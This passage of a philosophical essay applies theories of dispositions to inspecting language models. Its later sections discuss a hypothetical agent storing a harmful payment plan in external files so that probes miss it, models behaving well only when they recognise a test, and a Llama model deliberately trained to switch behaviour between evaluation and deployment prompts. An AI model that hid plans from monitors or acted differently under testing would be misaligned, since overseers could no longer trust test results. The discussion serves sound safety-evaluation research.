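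3. But some other microstructure could have played the brittleness role, and in that case, on Armstrong's view, brittleness would have been that other microstructure.
4. Therefore brittleness is not M.

Armstrong accepted step 3 and called his identification contingent. The first step is the one to deny, because his definition treats "brittleness" as short for "the property that plays the brittleness role". Like "the inventor of bifocals", this description can pick out different things in different possible worlds. "Brittleness is M" can therefore be true in our world and false in another without contradiction.

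This reply is consistent, but it concedes a good deal. In a world with other laws of nature, a different microstructure could make cups break. Those cups would be brittle, as ours are, but "brittleness" would refer to a different property there. The natural answer to what the two sets of cups have in common is that each has some property that plays the role, and Prior, Pargetter and Jackson think that brittleness is having such a property.

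Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that every disposition is distinct from its basis. It works by finding a possible situation in which an object has one without the other. If a bare disposition served as its own basis, there would be no such situation. McKitrick examines the case for distinct bases in *The bare metaphysical possibility of bare dispositions*.

### One instance of two properties

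Mumford gives up the claim that fragility in general is some structure and claims only that each *instance* of fragility is an instance of some structure. In the same way, a thimble can stand in for a missing white king in one chess set, and a coin in another. The king in the first game is the thimble, but kings in general are not thimbles. Philosophers call Mumford's theory a token identity theory and Armstrong's a type identity theory. The card house no longer causes a contradiction, because Mumford's theory does not imply that the vase and the card house have the same structure.

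Mumford also denies that he is reducing dispositions to something more basic. On his view, "fragile" and "having an irregular atomic structure" pick out the same state of the vase, but only "fragile" describes it by what it does.

A thimble can be many things at once because it is an object, but it is less obvious that an instance of a property can. In 1985, anticipating this kind of theory, Prior objected that she could not see what "property instance" means if a thing's instance of property A can also be its instance of a different property B. An instance of redness seems to be just the redness of a particular thing.

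Ryder's *Critical Notice of Stephen Mumford's Dispositions* develops a similar objection. Mumford believes in universals, which are properties that different things literally share and that are supposed to be wholly present in each of their instances. If one instance belongs to two universals, both are wholly present in it, and it is hard to say what makes them two. Ryder also considers sugar, whose structure makes it both dissolve in water and taste sweet. If the instance of solubility in a lump of sugar is the instance of that structure, and so is the instance of the disposition to taste sweet, then the lump's solubility is its disposition to taste sweet. Ryder calls this view bizarre.

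The rigid designation argument may also apply to particular instances of a disposition. Kripke used the original version against theories that identify pains with brain states, and it threatened the claim that a particular pain is a particular brain state as much as the general claim. If this vase's fragility could have rested on a different structure, then apparently it isn't identical with the structure it actually rests on. Mumford rejects this extension of the argument, but according to the Stanford entry, his book offers little support for the rejection.

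Even a single object can have more than one basis for a disposition. J. L. Mackie's example was a cloth that absorbs water both into its fibres and into the gaps between them. If its absorbency is identical with the structure of the fibres and also with the weave, the earlier contradiction arises again within one object. It is also hard to identify the absorbency with the two structures together, because if the fibres had a waterproof coating, water would still soak into the gaps and the cloth would still be absorbent.

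Ryder proposes to repair the view by dropping the claim that two universals share an instance. On this proposal, the dispositional and the categorical term both describe one property, which is neither purely dispositional nor purely categorical. This makes better sense of Mumford's own slogan that the distinction lies in our concepts and not in the world. But then "fragile" presumably describes one property in the vase and another in the card house, as in Heil's reply.

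### The second-order view and the charge of idleness

In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Prior, Pargetter and Jackson held that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from it, and are not causally active. The first two theses lead naturally to the view that a disposition is a *second-order* property, the property of having some property that meets a condition. Crane's example is soporificity. To be soporific is to have some chemical property that causes sleep, so two drugs with quite different chemistry can both be soporific.

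This deals with both earlier problems. The vase and the card house are both fragile because each has some structure that makes it break or collapse under a light knock. It doesn't matter that their structures differ, or that a different microstructure could have had the same effect.

The third thesis is harder to accept. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that when someone knocks the vase, its atomic structure is the only one of its properties needed to explain the breaking. Fragility is a different property, so it does nothing to cause the breaking. Yet people ordinarily say that the vase broke because it was fragile, and Mumford objects that the second-order view makes fragility superfluous.

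The argument assumes that an event cannot have two sufficient causes that are both at work, though it can have a spare sufficient condition. If a stone breaks a window just before a football would have hit it, the football would have been enough to break the window but didn't. On this view, fragility is like the football. Jonathan Schaffer has replied that events often have two sufficient causes at work, as perhaps when two stones reach the window together. If he is right, the atomic structure can be sufficient for the breaking and fragility can still be a cause of it.

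The Stanford entry suggests another way out by distinguishing causing an event from being causally relevant to it. A tall man's height is causally relevant to his stooping in a low room, though it does not itself cause him to stoop. In *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?* (2005), McKitrick surveyed accounts of causal relevance and concluded that dispositions count as relevant on the most plausible of them.

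Mellor offered a direct counterexample, which Crane reports. A twisted rod is put into liquid helium, becomes brittle and snaps. The cooling caused the brittleness, which caused the break. The case does not settle the matter, because a defender of the second-order view can redescribe every step. On that description, the cooling altered the rod's microstructure, the new microstructure made it snap, and the rod counted as brittle in between because it had that microstructure.

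Kistler objects to an assumption he finds on both sides of the debate, that only microscopic properties are causally effective. He argues that Armstrong never justified the step from "some categorical property is responsible" to "some microscopic property is responsible", and that a disposition could be a causally effective property of the whole object even if its parts explain how the object comes to have it. The house of cards illustrates his point, because its fragility depends on how whole cards are arranged, and examining the cardboard under a microscope would not reveal that arrangement.

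The charge that fragility is causally idle is less damaging than it sounds, because the second-order view accepts every cause that Armstrong thought broke the vase and denies only that fragility is a further one. Mentioning fragility is still informative because, as Kistler observes, it locates the responsible property in the glass and so excludes the possibility that the glass broke by landing on a mine.

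### Two pairs of weights, one function

Neural networks provide a very clean case of multiple realisation. Take a unit that multiplies its input x by an incoming weight a, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what remains by an outgoing weight b. Its contribution to the output is

y = b · max(0, a·x)

With a = 2 and b = 3, the unit outputs 3 · 2x = 6x for every positive x and zero otherwise. With a = 4 and b = 1.5, it outputs 1.5 · 4x, which is also 6x, and zero otherwise. The two units agree on every input, tested or not, and units with weights 1 and 6 or 12 and 0.5 would agree with them too. In general, multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The middle column below gives the number inside the unit before the outgoing weight acts on it.

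| Incoming a | Outgoing b | Inside the unit at x = 5 | Output at x = 5 | Output at x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −30 |

The disposition to output 6x for positive inputs and zero for the rest therefore cannot be identical with having the weights 2 and 3. A type identity theorist might reply that the first two units share a more abstract structure, since in both ab = 6. The condition must also require that a is positive, because the weights −2 and −3 in the last row multiply to 6 but the unit responds only to negative inputs. Together, these two requirements correctly sort every individual unit of this kind.

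The test fails when a network splits the computation between two units. If each unit has weights 1 and 3, it contributes 3x for positive x, and together the two give 6x, although neither passes the test. One can widen the test to add up the contributions of all the units, and widen it again for networks with more layers. Each revision brings the structural description closer to "whatever computes this function", which is the role itself.

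Units with the same function can still be affected differently by further training. Suppose training adds 1 to the incoming weight of each of the first two units. The first now gives 9x for positive x, and the second 7.5x. They had the same dispositions to respond to inputs but different dispositions to change under the same edit. An inspector who cares about what a model will become after more training has a reason to look at the weights even when two models behave identically.

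Many language models use units with a smoother curve, for which this exact trade between weights doesn't work, but swapping two units along with their connections still leaves the function unchanged.

### Looking for the same value in a second model

The implication for inspection is again an inference from the philosophers' views. Suppose researchers find a structure H in one model and establish that H is the basis of its honesty. They then examine a second model, from another developer, and do not find H.

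If Armstrong's type identity held for honesty, researchers who found the structure behind one model's honesty but did not find it in a second model could conclude that the second is not honest. A single structural test would work for every model, much as a chemist can test any liquid for water without knowing where it came from. On either of the other views, they could conclude nothing about the second model's honesty, since some other structure might make it honest. The mistake is more dangerous when researchers know the structure behind one model's lying, fail to find it in another, and conclude that the other is honest. The other model might lie because of a different structure, just as a house of cards is fragile for a different reason than glass.

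Finding H in the second model also wouldn't show that it has the disposition. A unit with weights 2 and 3 can add 6x to the total in one network and subtract 6x in another, where a later unit multiplies its output by −1. Researchers would have to check that H has the same effect in the second model.

A narrower kind of identity may be more useful in practice. Heil's reply suggested that fragility in glass could be one structure even though fragility in general isn't. Similarly, models fine-tuned from the same original weights might share the basis of a value, so a test that worked on one might work on the others. Experimenters would have to check this for each group of models, and also check whether activation patterns found in one model carry over to another.

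For unrelated models, an inspector's task is the same under Mumford's theory and the second-order view. On Mumford's theory, the structure found in a particular model is that model's honesty, while on the second-order view it is what makes the model honest. The inspector has to find each model's structure afresh, and has to know what honesty does before recognising anything as its basis. Similarly, someone who had seen only vases could work out that a house of cards is fragile by noticing that each card holds up another and that a light push would remove the support. They would be using what they know about the role of fragility and some elementary mechanics, not a list of known fragile structures.

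Someone inspecting a language model knows roughly how an honest model behaves but not how its internal structure produces that behavior. They can delete a structure that might be the basis of honesty and see whether the model starts to lie, but that shows only what the structure does on the inputs they try.

Suppose developers find and remove a structure that makes a model deceive its users, and the deception stops in their tests. The model could still have a second basis for the same disposition that operates in situations the tests didn't include, just as an absorbent cloth with waterproofed fibres can still soak up water between them. The developers would therefore also need to check for other bases.

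## Keys, locks and dispositions that depend on surroundings

When a locksmith replaces the lock on a front door, the old key can no longer open the door. The key has apparently lost a disposition without changing, so examining every atom of it wouldn't tell us whether it still opens the door. Inspectors of a language model face a version of this problem when a company keeps the same weights but changes the instructions, tools or memory used with them.

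### Boyle's key and McKitrick's examples

In 1666, Robert Boyle used the example of a lock and key to argue against the scholastic view that every quality of a body is a distinct entity inside it. Bucknell (2015) quotes the passage in his doctoral thesis, *Dispositions*. Boyle imagined the inventor of the first lock, which was only a piece of iron with a certain shape. When the inventor made a key to fit it, the lock and the key each gained a new capacity, though each was still the same piece of iron with the same shape. Sydney Shoemaker later adapted the example to his own front door.

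Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that the key's power to open the door is an *extrinsic* disposition, one that perfect duplicates need not share. The key after the locksmith's visit is a perfect duplicate of the key before it, but only the earlier one was disposed to open the door. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she held that this power has all the marks of a disposition. It has a stimulus (someone turns the key in the lock) and a manifestation (the door opens), and the key has it even while hanging on the hook.

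Her other examples include vulnerability, visibility, recognisability and the disposition to dissolve the contents of her pocket. Water has this last disposition while she carries a sugar cube there, but loses it when she swaps the sugar for a coin. A nestling becomes more vulnerable when its parents fly off, though nothing in the nestling has changed.

McKitrick also counted weight as an extrinsic disposition, namely the disposition to make a scale give a certain reading under gravity. Someone who makes a scale read 150 pounds on Earth would make it read about 25 on the Moon, with the same body. Alexander Bird replied that the person's mass is responsible for the reading, and that mass is the same in both places. He thought all extrinsic dispositions reduce to intrinsic ones in this way. But the reading also depends on the strength of gravity where the person is standing. Park (2017) goes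 further than Bird and rejects both McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and all six of her examples.

### Do duplicates share their dispositions?

McKitrick's conclusion conflicts with David Lewis's principle, in *Finkish Dispositions*, that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Most philosophers who write about dispositions have assumed this too, but the Stanford entry names only David Armstrong as having argued for it.

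In 1999 George Molnar wrote that any analysis of dispositions must preserve their intrinsicness, but in *Powers*, published in 2003, he called their intrinsicness only a highly plausible empirical hypothesis. An empirical hypothesis could have a counterexample, and the key might be one. However, Molnar also listed intrinsicness among the marks of a disposition in the same book, which makes the hypothesis hard to test, because anything extrinsic would then not count as a disposition.

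Bucknell reconstructs Molnar's argument against Boyle. Suppose someone makes a key, and one existing lock becomes openable while another doesn't. Boyle explained this by saying that the key is congruent with the first lock and not with the second. Molnar pointed out that congruence depends entirely on the shapes of the key and the lock, just as Everest's being taller than K2 depends entirely on their heights. Once both mountains exist, nothing more is needed for Everest to be taller.

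Bucknell's argument doesn't establish its conclusion that Boyle was wrong to call such powers extrinsic. Being taller than K2 isn't intrinsic to Everest, since Everest would lose the property if K2 grew enough. Likewise, the key's power to open the door follows from the intrinsic properties of the key and the lock together, but not from those of the key alone, and Lewis's principle is about each thing taken alone.

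Molnar did allow surroundings to matter in another way. He thought that a thing's location is not itself a power but can affect how the thing exercises its powers, as O'Connor (2004) explains in his review of *Powers*. For example, a magnet keeps its power to attract a nail when someone carries the nail into the next room.

### Opening this door and opening locks of this shape

Defenders of the duplicates principle can say that the key lost nothing when the locksmith removed the lock from the door, because it is still disposed to open locks of that shape. Shoemaker thought that the supposed power to open his front door was not a genuine property. Molnar suggested that the phrase refers to the key's intrinsic power over locks of a certain type.

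Bucknell supports Molnar's suggestion with the example of the Australian sheep shearer Jackie Howe. "The world's fastest shearer" and "Jackie Howe" can refer to the same man, and nobody concludes that there are two shearers. If someone beats Howe's record, the description then refers to somebody else, but Howe hasn't changed. Similarly, "the power to open my front door" refers to one power before the locksmith's visit and a different one afterwards, and the old key never had that second power.

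McKitrick thought it was pointless to reply that the key has a general power to open locks of a certain type. She argued that even if the power to open this particular door derives from that general power, it is still an extrinsic disposition. She added that Shoemaker wants a key that opens his door, and that the general power is useful to him only as a means to that.

The two sides agree on everything that anyone could check by handling the key and the lock, but they disagree about whether "disposed to open this door" names a property of the key. Bucknell is right that a true description of a thing doesn't always correspond to a special property in it. But that is a reason to be careful with all dispositional language, not just the extrinsic cases.

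### The model and its scaffold

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions also applies to language models. A company that deploys a model surrounds it with ordinary software, often called a *scaffold*, which assembles the model's inputs, runs its tools, stores its notes and decides when to call it again. Users notice some dispositions that belong to the weights and others that belong to the whole system.

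The weights and the program that runs them determine the scores for the next token on any input, including the system prompt. Temperature only affects how a token is then chosen from those scores. By contrast, a disposition to delete customers' files requires a tool that can delete files. Without one, the model can write a deletion command, but nothing will execute it. A disposition to bring up last month's complaint requires a memory store, because the weights keep no record of the conversation. If a model tends to agree with the agents it works with, the quality of its work will depend on whether they are careful or reckless.

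The scaffold can also change the chance of getting a harmful output at least once. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a destructive command each time it receives a certain input. A program that makes 100 independent calls to the same weights with that input has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such command (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Lewis described a similar case of two things sharing a disposition. If he and a certain disc came together, the disc would cause a sensation of yellow in him. One could credit the disposition to the disc, to Lewis or to the pair, and he thought that in simple cases it doesn't matter which. But it matters when the meeting changes only one of them. A model with a memory file is such a case, because each conversation changes the file but not the weights. If the system becomes careless after a thousand conversations, the cause may be the accumulated notes,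 in which case the same weights with an empty file would be as careful as on the first day.

### One model at two travel agencies

Suppose that two travel agencies use the same model with the same sampling settings. Agency A's system prompt tells the model to find customers the cheapest suitable fare. Agency B's prompt tells it to promote an airline that pays the agency commission. Both agencies' databases list that airline's flight at £140 and a rival's at £90. A customer at each agency asks whether there is anything cheaper than £140. At A, the model mentions the £90 flight 98% of the time, and at B only 15% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

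It is natural to say that the model is disposed to be honest at A and to mislead people at B. On that description its honesty is extrinsic, because the two copies of the weights are exact duplicates. But we can also describe the case in Lewis's way. Let q be the customer's question and the database listings, let a and b be the two system prompts, and let h(W, x) be the probability that a model with weights W mentions the cheaper flight on input x. Then

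h(W, a + q) = 0.98

h(W, b + q) = 0.15

and both equations are true of both copies. The copy at A would mislead customers if someone gave it B's prompt, and the copy at B would be honest with A's. They share one intrinsic disposition, which has two different stimuli. The weights play the part of a person's mass, and the system prompt plays the part of local gravity.

This redescription explains why swapping the prompts would swap the behaviour without any retraining. It also gives agency A a warning that its own records don't contain, since every conversation there may have been honest, yet the honesty depends on a paragraph of text that anyone with access to the settings can edit. An inspector can study h on a single copy and apply the results at both agencies. (Whether a value that comes from a prompt looks the same inside the network as one that comes from training is a separate question,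 for experiments to answer.)

However, B's customers want to know whether B's assistant will mislead them, just as Shoemaker wanted to know whether his key would open his door. The statement that the model is honest when its instructions are honest would be true but of little use to them.

The redescription also makes bad dispositions too easy to find. Bucknell reports that Elizabeth Prior noticed the same difficulty with fragility. Virtually any solid object will shatter under some conditions, so if that were enough, even steel beams would be fragile and the word would no longer be useful for sorting things. Similarly, a developer could probably find some prompt to make almost any capable model conceal a fare, for instance by asking it to play a crooked salesman in a comedy. Prior's solution was to specify the conditions, so that a thing is fragile under conditions N or fragile under conditions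 M. A developer can likewise state which set-ups a claim of honesty covers. But choosing those set-ups well requires knowing how people will use the model, which no one can learn from its weights.

A. D. Smith's wooden block shows why the choice matters. The block is sturdy on Earth but would shatter if struck on Neptune, even with the same inner constitution. Smith said that it becomes fragile on the journey, while Bucknell thinks it merely enters conditions where a disposition it already had can manifest. On either view, finding out how the block would behave on Neptune requires testing it under Neptune's conditions.

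The redescription is hardest to use when the model works through a long task with tools. Let xₜ be the input at step t, yₜ the model's output, and eₜ whatever the tools, users and other agents send back. The scaffold, written g, combines these into the next input:

yₜ is drawn from f(W, xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, yₜ, eₜ)

The weights appear only in the first line. By step 50, the input may contain traces of everything the model did in the previous 49 steps and of how the world responded. We can still call this a single disposition of the weights with a very long list of stimuli, but to find out which stimuli will occur, we also have to study the scaffold and the world.

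### When only the scaffold changes

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this dependence to object to inspecting models in isolation. In its hypothetical example, researchers develop very good *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations to detect, here, a goal or a plan. Developers then put the model into increasingly sophisticated scaffolds, and the representations of goals might spread into external memory or into the functions that call tools. The whole system would still behave as if it had goals, but the probes might not respond, because researchers designed them for the model alone.

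An agent that handles a company's payments might keep its plan in a text file. Each time the scaffold calls the model, it supplies one line of the file, such as an instruction to move £900 to a certain account. Together the transfers would empty the company's reserves, but on each call the model only has to follow one ordinary instruction. A probe for planning could therefore detect nothing on any of the calls. This example shows how the method could fail, but not how often it would.

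One reply is that a plan in a file does nothing until something reads it, and if the model reads it, a probe can examine the resulting activations. This helps only if the probe can recognise a model following one line of a harmful plan, which may look quite different from a model composing the plan. And if ordinary code reads the file and makes the payments, a probe on the model will detect nothing at that point.

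Moving plans out of the model could also make inspection easier if the system writes them in plain words, because text is easier to read than a network's activations. An inspector with access to all the files and tool calls, and enough time to read them, could notice that the payments add up to the company's reserves. The inspector could still miss a plan that the agents recorded in an abbreviated or misleading form.

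The more basic reply is that a scaffold can't make the weights respond differently to the same input. If inspectors knew how a model responds to every input, their knowledge would hold under any scaffold. In practice they have studied only some inputs, and a new scaffold may supply others. They then need to know whether their findings hold under the new scaffold. *Position* (2026), a paper on when claims about a model's internals generalise, discusses this kind of problem and points to causal transportability, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of when a causal finding from one setting holds in another.

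A simple calculation shows which part of a finding carries over. Suppose that a model with certain weights gives a harmful response to 50% of inputs of a risky kind and to 0.1% of all others. If 1% of the inputs in a chat service are risky, the overall rate of harm is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6%

In a new scaffold that gives the model access to a payments system, 30% of the inputs might be risky, and the rate would be

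0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 15%

The overall rate from the chat service is a bad guide to the new scaffold, but the two separate rates still apply as long as the risky inputs are alike in both settings. If the payments system produces a kind of input that nobody has studied, no measured rate applies to it.

Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since a model that passes a thousand tests in a chat window may never have had the chance to move money. The objection therefore doesn't favour tests over inspection. Whichever method evaluators use, they have reason to report the set-up, including its tools and memory, with the results and to check again when the set-up changes.

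## A model that complies when it recognises a test, and the limits of behavioural sampling

Developers usually test a chat model on thousands of conversations before release, and users may then have hundreds of millions with it. If the tests reveal no failures, developers can put a statistical upper bound on the failure rate after release, provided that the later conversations resemble the tests. This condition fails if the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

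### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model fails in each conversation with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The 3% limit after 100 honest answers, in the discussion of Armstrong's rubber band, was calculated the same way. After ten thousand conversations without a failure, the upper bound is 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million further conversations from the same distribution would contain about 30,000 failures.

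The bound is an upper limit, and the true number of failures might be zero. The bound also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also projects failures by multiplying a measured rate by the number of queries, but it uses three definitions of failure. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, answered with gibberish 6.10% of the time, which counts as a failure only under the broadest definition.

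The rarer a failure is, the weaker the evidence a clean test result provides against it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for public test sets such as AdvBench, which contains 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of such requests has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure that common. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 95% chance of passing the same test, and even a test with 10,000 requests would miss the failure 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million, a developer would need 300 million conversations without a failure.

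These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies a standard correction. If each template yields 25 prompts and the correlation within a template is 0.1, then 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. Sampling each prompt repeatedly can also make results hard to interpret. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each prompt. Readers can't calculate from those numbers what share of responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

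### Questions nobody asked

The bound applies only to conversations drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and real use may differ from them as much as the payments system differed from the chat service. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions people had asked chatbots. On a scale based on shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real questions. But the real questions came from ordinary use, and the test sets may resemble genuine attacks much more closely, as their designers intended. No large public collection of genuine attacks exists to check this against.

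Testers can't close the gap by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to get through the sensible ones. Every practical test therefore relies on the model responding similarly to similar inputs.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how wrong a tester can be when this fails. One of the examples is a self-driving car that engineers tested on few snowy roads and that someone then buys in a snowy region. Let ε be the probability of snow in a test, δ its probability in real use, and L the additional harm that the car does in snow. However a tester estimates the real risk from m random tests, the average error in the worst case is at least

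(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

With 10,000 tests, a 1 in 100,000 chance of snow in each test, snow on 30% of the buyer's trips, and L = 1 (the car always crashes in snow and never otherwise), the formula gives an error of about 7 percentage points. There is a 90% chance that no test includes snow, in which case a car that handles snow well and one that always crashes in it produce identical results. The tester must then give both cars the same estimate, although their true crash risks on the buyer's trips are 0 and 30%.

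Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each question based on earlier answers. This doesn't help if the triggers are scattered without a pattern, since m questions then hit one with probability at most mε. Snow does have a pattern, and an engineer who thought of it could test in January. A third tester can look inside the model with a probe for the trigger, and needs a finite number of samples, which the theorem specifies. But the framework also lets this tester draw samples from real use. For a probe of quality 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the theorem requires about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk within 5 points at 95% confidence. Someone who could score the model's answers on real inputs directly would need about 740 by the same statistical inequality, so much of the third tester's advantage comes from access to real use.

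### Evaluation awareness and Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted many times the legal limit. More laboratory tests would have produced more good results. Investigators discovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

A model has the corresponding property, *evaluation awareness*, when its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. As the cars show, this requires no consciousness. Some researchers also use the term for just the ability to tell tests from real use, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it do not always occur together. Evaluation awareness can also distort test results in either direction. According to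 *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because of signs that it is being tested, or badly because of signs that its actions are simulated and will have no consequences.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem formally. An *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure together with the conversations it can produce. A *latent hypothesis* specifies how the model behaves in every possible conversation, tested or not, so it corresponds roughly to a value disposition. A model is evaluation-aware if its responses depend on Z, which is any information it receives that correlates with the regime, such as a phrase in the system prompt. The theorem applies whether this dependence is strategic or a result of fragility. The *indistinguishability set* contains every latent hypothesis that would produce the same test results, with the same probabilities,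 as the true one.

The theorem has three assumptions.

1. The tester observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which behaviour depends on Z.
3. Two different hypotheses agree in every tested conversation and diverge in others.

It concludes that no test in that regime can establish from behaviour alone which of the two hypotheses is true. In the proof, the probability of a test conversation is the product, over all turns, of the probabilities that the tester sends each message and that the model gives each response, averaged over the values Z takes in testing. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every response in the tested conversations, so each conversation has the same probability under both. Any score computed from the conversations therefore has the same distribution under both, however many times the tester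 repeats the procedure.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second. The small networks A and B described earlier, which agree on every number up to 100, satisfy the first and third assumptions for any test below 100, and neither reacts to being tested. Evaluation awareness matters because it keeps the third assumption true as the tests improve. A tester who tries numbers up to 200 will find that B differs from A. But if a model changes its behaviour only when there are no signs of testing, every new question may still contain those signs, however much the tester varies the questions.

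A simulation in Santos-Grueiro's paper shows how much an agent's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour elsewhere. Agents crossed a grid containing lava and a bridge, and in the tests visible guardrails always surrounded the bridge. One agent avoided lava everywhere. The other avoided it only where there were many guardrails, and otherwise took a risky short cut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When the guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent's failure rate was 0.024% and the second's was 48.381%.

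Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the mutual information between the model's input and its regime (test or use), which measures how much the input reveals about the regime. The probability of any response can differ between the regimes by at most √(2I). If someone guessing the regime from the input would be right only 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This gives little assurance about rare harms, because a model that never deleted a customer's files in testing could still do so in one real conversation in ten. For the difference to be limited to 0.01 of a point, the guesser could be right no more than 50.005% of the time. A follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), tried to suppress the information about the regime inside several families of models.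 The effect varied between models and did not increase steadily with the strength of the suppression.

### The switch in Llama-3.2-3B

To show that a real language model can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to respond differently in evaluation and deployment. Its only task was to output one of two harmless labels. The correct label was REFUSE when the system prompt announced an evaluation in the standard wording, and COMPLY when it announced deployment. On requests held back from training, the model chose correctly 100% of the time in both conditions. A tester who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen only REFUSE.

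The second experiment kept the meaning of the two prompts but changed their wording, in 2,880 cases.

| Reworded prompt | REFUSE | COMPLY | Neither label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant as evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 | 1,440 |
| Meant as deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 | 1,440 |

The model gave the intended label in 459 cases, or 15.9%. Santos-Grueiro subtracts this from 100% and treats the difference of about 84 points as a measure of how uncertain the model's policy remains after testing. Much of that difference comes from the two thirds of cases in which the model gave neither label. When it gave one, it almost always chose REFUSE, whichever prompt it received. The switch thus depended on particular words rather than on anything like an understanding that it was being tested.

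That makes the switch cruder than the evaluation awareness people worry about, but no easier to find. A tester who paraphrased the deployment prompt would have seen COMPLY once in 1,440 attempts, while one who copied the real prompt would have seen it immediately. The experiment shows that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the switch was put there on purpose.

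### Is this ordinary underdetermination?

A critic can reply that the theorem restates a familiar point in the philosophy of science, that any finite evidence fits endlessly many theories. A kitchen scale that has been right a thousand times might still be wrong for Italian flour, but cooks trust it anyway. Mellor made a similar reply to Armstrong's rubber band argument. People trust the scale because they prefer simple theories and know something about how scales work, and they could judge models in the same way.

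The critic is right about the logic, and Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the connection with underdetermination. But the source of a developer's confidence matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before testing a developer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe everywhere, 8% likely to be openly unsafe, and 2% likely to be safe only in tests. Ten thousand clean tests eliminate the openly unsafe possibility. A clean record was equally likely under the other two, so their relative odds stay at 45 to 1, and the probability that the model is safe only in tests rises slightly, to 2.2%. The developer may be justified in holding those odds, but the justification has to come from something other than the tests.

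The critic might defend such odds by appealing to simplicity, since a model that behaves well everywhere seems simpler than one with a switch. Santos-Grueiro answers that ordinary fine-tuning easily produced the switch in Llama, so training doesn't reliably exclude such policies. This answer is weak because the training examples required a switch, and the critic claims that switches don't appear when training doesn't require them.

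There is better evidence that a model might easily learn to switch its behaviour when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six models to separate test prompts from real-use prompts, and the probes worked to some degree in all six. At the best layer, the chance that a probe ranked a random test prompt above a random real one was over 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network that already represents something close to this distinction would only need to connect it to its behaviour. However, the probes might be responding to formatting that is common in tests.

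Prior knowledge gives less reassurance about language models than about scales or planets. Planets don't move differently when an astronomer observes them, and nobody had a reason to build a scale that misweighs Italian flour. Volkswagen, however, had a reason to build software that behaved differently during emissions tests. A developer who repeatedly fixes the faults found in testing and then retests is selecting for models that do well on tests, even with no intention to deceive anyone.

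Experiments have so far given mixed results on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several. Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2025 that only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than one percentage point when conditions suggested oversight. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's remarks about being tested have limited effect on what it then does. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. The one-point threshold can also miss differences that matter when the concern is rare harm, since one percent of 100 million conversations is a million.

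### Separating a value from a surface preference

Testers can't rule out every rival hypothesis, but they can rule out particular ones they have thought of. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind for what models infer about other people's values. In its example, the user of a healthcare assistant always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. The assistant can't tell from these choices whether the user cares about explanations or about the specialty, and if it guesses wrong, it will recommend the wrong surgeon.

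In each trial, the model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user consistently prefers, say, a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that acts justly. Avoiding harm is the deep value here, formality is the surface preference, and both fit every choice. The model then predicts whether the same user would pick an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that acts justly. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the proportion of predictions that follow the deep value, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

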